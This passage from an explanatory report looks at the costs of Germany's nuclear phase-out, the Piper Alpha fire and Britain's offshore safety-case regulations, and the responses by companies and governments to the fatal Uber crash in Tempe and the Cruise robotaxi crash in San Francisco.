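Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, using hourly data on German electricity from 2010 to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would generate given demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions, then ran it with and without the closures and compared the results. The closures reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Plants burning hard coal replaced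 28.5 of these, extra net imports 10.2 and gas plants 8.3. The comparison accounted for the growth of wind and solar power, much of which would have happened anyway.

The researchers next estimated how much extra pollution each plant emitted and how many deaths that pollution caused. They valued each death at $7.9 million, a standard type of estimate based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death.

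| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year (billions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution (about 1,100) | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower costs of accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The total depends on some of the modeling choices. When Jarvis and colleagues used air monitors near the plants to estimate the extra pollution, the cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion, though this method counted only people within 20 kilometers of a plant. The overall cost fell to $6.4 billion when they valued each death at $3 million, or to $10.4 billion when they instead assumed that the phase-out also sped up the building of renewables. In the published version, which used data up to 2019, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost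 at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even the top of that range is well below the original estimate, but still many times the estimated savings from lower accident risk and less waste.

Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. The campaign group WePlanet gives more than 24,000 in one version of a report and about 19,200 in another. Jarvis and colleagues' rate of 1,100 a year would come to about 13,000 over twelve years. WePlanet also describes 24,000 as roughly six times even the most pessimistic estimates of Chernobyl's death toll, which implies a toll of about 4,000. The World Health Organization figure that AI Impacts cites is more than twice that, so WePlanet's comparison is exaggerated.

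These numbers compare the phase-out with a Germany that kept its reactors running. Some of the reactors would have closed in those years anyway under the plan from 2000, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of reacting to Fukushima. The effects also depend on what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed coal plants at the same pace and built enough wind, solar and storage to replace both, the phase-out would have killed fewer people, though construction would have cost more.

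In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, links this support to an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and to memories of Chernobyl. Deschenes also notes that people can trace a nuclear accident to its source, whereas nobody can say which people who died of lung or heart disease would have lived if a particular coal plant had run less. The availability heuristic would predict this difference in salience, but the difference does not prove that Germans would change their minds if they knew the figures.

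### What average death rates leave out

A low average does not rule out a small chance of an accident much worse than any on record. If reactors very rarely have accidents that kill hundreds of thousands of people, we would learn little about the danger from several decades without one. Jarvis and colleagues tested this objection by asking how likely a major accident would have to be for the phase-out to pay for itself. They compared the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost, about $750 billion, with the cost of 21 years of the phase-out, about $250 billion. The phase-out would break even only if Germany would otherwise have had a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale over those years.

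The real chance was probably far lower. They cite an estimate that an accident as bad as Fukushima has a 50 percent chance of happening somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so even the shorter interval implies a chance of only about 1 percent over 21 years. At those odds, the phase-out would break even only if the accident cost about $25 trillion, more than thirty times the highest estimate for Fukushima. The published study's lower cost for the phase-out would reduce that threshold, but not by enough to make such an accident plausible. A government could still choose to pay a lot to rule out a national catastrophe, but only if it were extremely averse to risk.

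A count of deaths also omits other harm from an accident, such as the homes, jobs and communities that many people lost when they left Fukushima. A monetary estimate covers more of this harm. Jarvis and colleagues note that Japanese society will bear most of Fukushima's cost, while the company that owned the plant will bear much less. People have reason to be wary of a company that earns the profits from a reactor but pays only part of the cost of an accident.

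Distrust of operators can also be a reasonable response to evidence about how they behave. Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco. Someone who learns that a regulator was too close to the industry should put less trust in its other safety assurances, including those about reactors that have never failed. This is a good reason to reform the regulator and check other plants, but a weaker reason to close reactors in another country, with different owners and regulators, and burn more coal.

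Publishing better death rates may therefore not settle the matter. In *The Perils of a Half-Built Bridge*, a law article on the nuclear debate, Leiter criticizes research on risk perception for assuming, often without saying so, that policy would improve if the public came to agree with scientists about risk. People who agree on the death rate can still disagree about evacuation, nuclear waste and whom to trust.

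### Which changes made reactors safer

The NRC credits the changes after Three Mile Island with significantly improving safety at American plants. The agency is judging its own work, but its claim is consistent with the record since then, in which about a hundred reactors have run for most of the period and none has had a worse accident. It is impossible to tell from that record how much the rules contributed, because operators were also gaining experience and inspecting one another through their new institute.

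The most convincing changes corrected a known cause of the accident. Better instruments and training make operators less likely to leave a reactor short of water again while believing it has too much. More reliable relief valves make the same sequence less likely to begin. Programs for sharing operating data and the duty to report significant events let one plant learn from a fault at another before it does any harm. There is less direct evidence that resident inspectors improve safety, though inspectors who are at a plant every day have more chance to notice problems than those who visit occasionally.

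After Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and required plants to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis before they could restart. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor if both the grid and the built-in backup power failed. This equipment can help no matter what caused the outage, whereas a higher sea wall mainly protects a plant against another tsunami.

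## The Piper Alpha fire and the offshore safety case

After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required every offshore operator to identify the dangers in its own operations and convince a regulator that it had them under control. This rule was much broader than an order to install backup pumps.

### The fire

The American company Occidental ran Piper Alpha, a platform about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen. It was built to produce oil, and Occidental later added gas equipment beside the control room and under the living quarters. In *Piper Alpha*, the chemical engineers Macleod and Richardson trace the fire to two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid (mainly propane) that forms when the gas cools. On July 6, 1988, one pump was out of service. Workers had removed its pressure relief valve for maintenance and almost certainly covered the opening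 with a metal plate, which nobody had tested for leaks. At about 9:45 p.m. the other pump stopped and would not restart, so the operators apparently turned to the one that was out of service.

A permit-to-work system should prevent this mistake by recording which equipment is unsafe to start. But the pump and its valve had separate permits. The operators knew that maintenance on the pump had not yet begun, but they probably did not know that the valve was missing. The valve's permit was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade rather than location. The valve's position was also one floor above the pump, and supervisors did not review suspended permits when shifts changed.

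A leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate most likely caused the first explosion, at about 10 p.m. The blast broke an oil line and started a large fire. Water might have cooled the nearby gas pipelines, but Occidental usually kept the fire pumps on manual to avoid sucking in divers, and nobody could reach the pumps through the smoke. Two neighboring platforms kept sending oil into a shared pipeline for 40 minutes to an hour. Some of it flowed back to Piper Alpha and burned beneath the gas pipelines, which burst at about 10:20, 10:50 and 11:20.

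The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 men took shelter in the main accommodation block and died there when it slid into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived by climbing down ropes or jumping. Two members of a rescue crew also died. Smoke killed 109 of the victims. The public inquiry concluded that far fewer might have died in the accommodation if someone had told the men there to get out however they could, according to the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

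One fire among the 217 installations then in the North Sea was too little evidence to estimate how often such fires happen, but its causes were more informative. Ten months before the fire, a worker had died on Piper Alpha in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in permits and shift handovers. The government prosecuted Occidental, but the weaknesses remained.

### From the inquiry to the regulations

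A week after the fire, the government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to lead a public inquiry. The inquiry sat for 180 days between November 1988 and February 1990, according to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*. Cullen's report came out on November 12, 1990, two years and four months after the fire, and the government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations.

The Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, carried out its own technical investigation, and in 1989 the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. This narrower rule was Britain's first binding action, and it came within about a year and a half of the fire, well before the inquiry finished.

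Cullen wanted one agency to handle all offshore safety. In April 1991 the government moved the work to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated hazardous plants on land. Parliament gave HSE full legal powers in March 1992. That November ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, which took effect in May 1993. Existing installations had until the end of November 1995, more than seven years after the fire, to get a safety case accepted.

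Public attention did not last that long. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1991), the energy secretary described a letter from a victim's widow, whose family and friends feared that the press, the public and Parliament were forgetting North Sea safety. By then, however, the government had publicly committed to a detailed list of reforms, so carrying them out depended less on continuing alarm.

### Why Britain chose a general duty

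The inquiry could not be certain what had caused the first explosion, because most of the evidence was on the seabed and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. Macleod and Richardson suggest that this uncertainty was useful, since companies with good permit systems might otherwise have decided they had nothing to learn. But even if the cause had been certain, a narrow fix would have been inadequate, because a perfect permit system would not have fixed the problems with the fire pumps or the evacuation plan.

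These faults all stemmed from how Occidental managed safety. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* quotes a later speech in which Cullen criticized a failure to identify and assess hazards systematically, and called it "a dangerously superficial approach". The existing regulations were mostly detailed requirements that inspectors checked, and a company could meet them all without considering what its workers would do if helicopters could not land.

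Platforms also differ too much for one set of detailed rules to suit them all. The former HSE regulator Peter Wilkinson makes this argument in a 2011 review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a critical paper by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Cullen still expected some detailed rules to remain, and Britain kept some alongside the safety case requirement.

The idea also predated the fire. In 1980 an official committee under J. H. Burgoyne had recommended that offshore regulation set goals and that a single agency enforce them. Britain had also required safety reports from hazardous plants on land since 1984, following a dioxin release at Seveso in Italy and a 1974 explosion at Flixborough that killed 28 workers. Barrell, who ran HSE's new offshore division, explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that those reports only had to give information,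 whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the safety arrangements were adequate. This history fits Birkland's prediction that advocates will use a disaster to promote a remedy they already favor, though Cullen developed the remedy considerably.

A ban would have been very costly, since the fire alone affected a tenth of Britain's oil production. Frank Dobson, who led the opposition's attack on the government in the 1990 debate, stressed the importance of oil and gas to the economy. He wanted Occidental prosecuted and the industry made safer, but he did not call for an end to drilling.

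### What the operator must show

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. An operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely each accident is and how bad it would be, and chosen suitable measures to control the risks. It must also show that its management system can keep those measures working, including when contractors do the work, and that it has arranged independent audits of that system.

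British law generally requires operators to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Barrell explains that a company may reject a precaution only if it can prove that the cost is out of proportion to the risk.

The operator of an oil or gas production platform submits the safety case at least six months before starting work, and cannot start until HSE and the responsible government minister jointly accept it. HSE assesses the cases, and in the early years it often sent them back with questions. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counted 13 problems that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might have prevented it. Some operators installed new equipment or improved the fire protection of escape routes as a result. These reviews need many specialists. HSE's offshore division grew from about 100 staff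 to 226 in its first year and aimed for 400 by 1994.

If the operator makes a material change to the installation, it must revise the case and get the revision accepted. It must also review the whole case at least every five years. The 1992 regulations required companies to resubmit their cases every three years, but according to Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, a 2006 change let a case last for the installation's lifetime. The regulator can order a review or revision at any time. If it rejects the revision, it can suspend the case, which shuts the installation down.

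Operators also commit an offense if they do not follow the procedures in their safety case, unless following them would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case. If these rules had applied to Piper Alpha and its safety case had described automatic fire pumps, leaving the pumps on manual could have been a crime.

### Whether the rules reduced accidents

No platform fire in British waters since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed nearly as many people. That is weak evidence that the safety case works, because such disasters were rare under the old rules too.

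In its 1995 evaluation, HSE examined risk estimates from the safety cases of 13 installations. The estimates implied four deaths a year across all 13 before the planned improvements and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, which suggests that serious danger had not been confined to Piper Alpha. But these deaths were modeled, and some of the improvements had not yet been made. HSE also acknowledged that the regulations were probably not the only cause, because companies had been making their own changes since the fire.

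The evaluation's surveys have the same problem. Of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72 percent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. The industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations by the end of 1995.

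Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure of offshore safety than deaths because they are common enough to count and can lead to fires. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied leaks from 1995 to 2011, accounting for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth. They found that leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year and credited both the companies and the regulator.

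The study cannot establish that safety cases caused the fall in leaks. Its data begin after the regulations took effect, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. The downward trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included the oil price. When they estimated each year separately, only 2008 and 2009 had significantly fewer leaks than 1995. Better equipment could also have produced a gradual decline under almost any rules.

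The recent record is good in some respects. HSE (2022) counted four deaths in ten years and 91 leaks in 2021, compared with an average of 215 leaks a year between 1992 and 2012, though oil production had also fallen. The industry body OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reported no major leaks for the fifth year in a row. But HSE warned companies in 2018 that progress on safety was stagnating. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) found that failure to isolate equipment properly, for example before maintenance, was still a main cause of leaks, and a mistake of this kind probably started the Piper Alpha fire.

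### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case was full of errors and did not identify the danger. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. BAE Systems, which prepared it, left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it anyway. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the deaths.

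Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that an aircraft was safe. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with effort in proportion to the risk, and written in-house where possible by people who knew the aircraft. He also called for an independent authority to regulate military airworthiness.

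Leveson raises a similar concern about confirmation bias, that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Wilkinson replies that this is why a regulator has to challenge each case rigorously, and considers Nimrod a badly flawed version of the approach. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore regime and has some stake in defending it, but accepts Leveson's point that there have been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work.

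An independent regulator makes a repeat of Nimrod less likely offshore, but still possible. In 1995 managers were already complaining of bureaucracy, and more than a fifth of the workers surveyed thought that HSE wrote the safety cases. By 2018 some safety specialists were warning that companies had begun to treat safety cases as a box-ticking exercise. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* addresses this risk by stating that HSE is most likely to order an early review if it suspects that a case no longer matches what happens on the installation.

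### The American choice after Deepwater Horizon

The United States considered the British approach after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011) lists several efforts to promote safety cases, including a letter from researchers to the presidential commission on the spill. The commission recommended risk-based regulation of each facility, similar to the North Sea system.

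The government had already chosen a different course. It suspended deepwater drilling within weeks and lifted the suspension that October, when it also issued new rules. Some covered what had failed in the accident, such as the cement that seals a well and the blowout preventer meant to close it in an emergency. Another required companies to run audited safety management programs. These programs overlap with part of a British safety case, but American companies did not have to get the regulator to accept an overall argument that an installation was safe before operating it.

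The United States had new drilling rules within six months, while Britain took more than four years to make its safety case regulations. The American government could act quickly partly because it was adding requirements to an existing system. Adopting safety cases would have required a regulator with enough specialists to challenge the companies' arguments. Wilkinson thought American offshore regulators had, at least in the past, lower status and pay than those in Britain and Australia.

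## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

When a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, the state had hardly any rules on such cars to tighten. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

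### Why the car did not stop

The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make rules.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software predicted an object's path based partly on the object's type, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

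| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and prediction | Car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object, either still or traveling along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first still, then traveling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
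| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Holds off emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not use Herzberg's steady movement across the road to predict where she would go next. Uber also had not programmed the software to anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk.

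Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during autonomous driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

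That left the safety driver to prevent the crash, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and looked down again from six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

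### How Uber ran its tests

The NTSB regarded the driver's distraction as a typical result of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had put two people in each car, but about five months before the crash it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others.

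Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely, but the software they were testing did not account for them.

Fortune (2018) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, warned executives days before the crash that the company's self-driving cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles". Uber's records show far fewer collisions, with 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over eighteen months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber. Miller's figure may have included minor damage and cars that people were driving manually. *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says* (Gonzalez) describes company documents showing that the cars also struggled to go 13 miles without a driver intervening.

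Every car in Uber's fleet had the same software fault until it was fixed. When Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

### How the public reacted

AAA, the American motoring organization, had been asking drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

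| Survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

*American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (AAA, 2018) attributes the ten-point rise in fear of self-driving vehicles in spring 2018 to recent crashes. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, as the 2025 one did, the rise is too large to be sampling error alone. But the December 2017 figure was unusually low. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) notes that fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and that even after the crash it stayed below its early 2017 level. Some of the increase may therefore have been a return to normal.

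The later figures do not show a steady recovery either. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports an AAA survey in which fear of the technology rose from 55 to 68 percent in one year. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which covers a separate series of surveys, found that people became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years but more comfortable with fully automated trains. With so many years and other incidents since the Tempe crash, nobody can say how much it contributed to these changes.

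In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) analyzed the 1.7 million tweets that Khan cites, from the 15 days before and after the crash. The negative share rose from 14 to 46 percent among tweets about self-driving technology, but only from 19 to 30 percent among tweets about Uber. People seem to have taken the crash as a sign about self-driving cars in general, which fits the idea of signal value, although many tweets about Uber must have concerned ordinary rides. Software that scores the tone of tweets may also count a neutral report of a death as negative, so the increase may partly reflect how many people were sharing the news.

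Neither the AAA surveys nor the tweets can isolate the effect of Herzberg's death. Later that month, the driver of a Tesla Model X died in California while using Autopilot, and Penmetsa and colleagues analyzed the two crashes together. Tempe police released video from inside the Uber car, and newspapers published the company's internal documents. People were reacting to all of this at once, including evidence that Uber had been careless.

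An earlier death had much less effect. The consulting firm AlixPartners ran surveys before and after news broke that a driver had died in a Tesla on Autopilot (Fortune, 2016). Awareness of self-driving technology rose by about ten points, while interest in it fell by only about three. Slovic's work on dread would predict a stronger reaction to Herzberg's death, because she had no say in Uber's tests, while the Tesla driver had chosen to use Autopilot. The comparison between the two deaths is rough because the surveys asked different questions.

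Other pedestrian deaths drew far less attention. Cars killed 11 pedestrians in the Phoenix area that week, including Herzberg, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Pedestrian Deaths By Car In Phoenix Area Last Week*. The NTSB later told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, or about 100 a day.

### How much one death should change the estimate

These comparisons don't adjust the death counts for miles driven. Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) put Uber's total at about 3 million miles, which fits the company's own milestones. Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that Uber reached its first million about a year after it began offering rides in Pittsburgh in September 2016. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber's AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+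 Autonomous Miles* reported that the second million took 100 days. At that pace, Uber would have been a little short of 3 million on the day of the crash.

American drivers were involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in 3 million miles is 0.036. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the chance that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have at least one death in that distance is 1 − e^(−0.036), or about 3.5 percent. The crash is therefore some evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. But 3.5 percent is not the probability that they were as safe, because that probability also depends on how safe one believed the cars were before the crash.

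Bayesian statistics represents such a belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible death rates. A gamma distribution is convenient here because a prior with parameters *a* and *b* has the same weight as having seen *a* deaths in *b* million miles. Its average rate is *a*/*b*. Updating it after the crash adds one death and 3 million miles, so the new average is (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 3).

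Suppose two people start with an average estimate equal to the death rate of human drivers. One has a weak prior, equivalent to observing half a death in about 42 million miles, and the other has a strong prior, equivalent to observing 12 deaths in a billion miles.

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate before the crash | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average estimate after the crash | 3.4 | 1.3 |
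| 95 percent range after the crash | 0.2 to 10.5 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Probability that the cars are worse than humans, before | 32% | 46% |
| Probability that the cars are worse than humans, after | 78% | 57% |

The same death nearly triples one person's estimate and raises the other's by 8 percent. In 2018 the weak prior was much easier to defend, because no company had driven anywhere near a billion miles autonomously. But weak priors vary widely. One equivalent to having seen a tenth of a death in 8.3 million miles also starts at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and the crash would raise that estimate to 9.7. So it was reasonable to become considerably more worried about Uber's cars, but not to put a precise number on the danger. An early commentary on Robohub similarly called the death "uncomfortably soon" but expressed doubt that it revealed much statistically.

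The calculation also depends on which companies' miles are included. Waymo (2018) announced in February that its cars had driven 5 million miles on public roads. Adding these to Uber's gives 8 million, and the chance of at least one death at the human rate rises from 3.5 to about 9 percent. The estimate from the weak prior hardly changes, falling from 3.4 to 3.0, because the one death affects it much more than the extra miles do.

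The argument for using the whole industry's miles is that the public would have reacted to the first death whichever company caused it. Counting only Uber's miles makes the death look more surprising than it was. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Bishop, 2018) quotes an engineer who also used too few miles. The engineer supposed that the death had happened in California, where driverless cars covered about 485,000 miles in 2017, and got a death rate roughly 200 times that of human drivers. But the death happened in Arizona, and the estimate leaves out every mile driven there.

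Pooling the companies' miles assumes that their cars were about equally dangerous, and there was good reason to doubt this. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reports that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than its competitors' for over a year. Uber's own miles are therefore the better basis for deciding whether to let Uber test. A legislator writing rules for every company needs the industry's miles, but would learn more from the causes of the crash. The discarded tracking data and delayed braking were Uber's design choices, but automation complacency could affect any company that relied on one person to watch a car that usually drove well.

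### What governments did

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there on March 26, eight days after Herzberg's death. The suspension was the first binding action, and it applied only to Uber. Weeks earlier, the governor had signed an order letting companies run cars with nobody inside if they sent the state a written statement that they met a few basic conditions. Tests with a safety driver did not require a statement. When the NTSB published its report twenty months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

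Pennsylvania responded more broadly, but with voluntary guidance. A state task force set up in 2016 issued it in July 2018, and members told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. For tests above 25 mph, it called for either a second person in the front seat or a driver with enhanced training. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, but all six testing in the state got one, after the state made each of them supply more information. California, which already required permits, went ahead in April 2018 with rules for testing cars with nobody inside.

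Congress was already working on a national law before the crash. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. The bills would have exempted many more self-driving cars from existing vehicle standards and limited the states' power to set their own. They would also have made companies submit safety reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets those standards. Some Democratic senators were already holding up the Senate bill because they thought its safety provisions were too weak. The crash strengthened their argument, but the bill also faced disputes over states' powers and customers' right to sue, so it is hard to say whether it would otherwise have passed. It expired with that Congress at the start of 2019.

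Public alarm therefore coincided with the failure of a bill that would have loosened the rules by widening exemptions and tightened them by requiring safety reports. The reports remained voluntary. NHTSA's guidance, revised in October 2018, listed 12 topics for companies to cover but gave no way to judge whether their precautions were adequate. By November 2019, 16 developers had submitted a report, although California alone had approved 62 for testing.

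The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them. It also urged Arizona to have experts review each company's plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers before granting a permit. The Arizona proposal resembles a small-scale version of the British offshore safety case. In 2021, NHTSA instead began requiring companies to report crashes.

Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This outcome fits the experiments in which people blamed the human more when both the human and the machine made mistakes, but the prosecutors were also applying criminal laws written for individual drivers.

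Uber closed its Arizona program in May 2018, as Pullen (2018) reports in *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*. The company returned to public roads that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. By then it had set up a separate safety department. Two years later it sold the self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, for a stake in that company. The crash set Uber's program back badly, but the division was expensive to run and far from making a profit, so Uber might have sold it anyway.

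## Cruise's crash in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. General Motors owned about 80 percent of Cruise. Unlike Arizona in 2018, California already had detailed rules for driverless cars, and it suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. By then state officials believed that Cruise had withheld the worst part of the accident from them, so it is hard to tell how much of the punishment was for the crash itself.

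### The expansion that August

Two state agencies regulated Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Until then, Cruise could charge only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

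City agencies had objected to the expansion early that year, and the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved it, summarizes their complaints. Between late May and December 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also obstructed a fire vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and entered emergency scenes. The city wanted to keep the service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. CPUC staff decided that these were objections to settled policy, which are not grounds for a protest under the commission's rules. Cruise argued that its cars' technical performance was a matter for the DMV.

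A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reports that an ambulance took away the passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet while the department investigated recent crashes. That left Cruise with 50 cars by day and 150 at night, according to Quartz.

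In KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, Cruise defended its record by saying that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in seven months. This suggests that collisions with emergency vehicles were rare. It does not show how often the cars obstructed emergency crews, because companies did not have to report every unplanned stop.

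### Two collisions and a pullover

The most detailed account of the October crash comes from Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis along with a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to examine its dealings with regulators.

At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian entered a crosswalk at Market Street against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The robotaxi had begun to brake only a quarter of a second earlier and was still going 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe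 injuries.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her once the Nissan had struck her, and that the robotaxi might not have been able to either. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid her but could not recognize that another car was about to hit someone in the next lane. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the robotaxi's driving from before the Nissan hit her or only afterward. There was very little time to react afterward, but a cautious driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing someone standing in the road. Exponent itself reported that the robotaxi was tracking both her and the Nissan, and that the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision.

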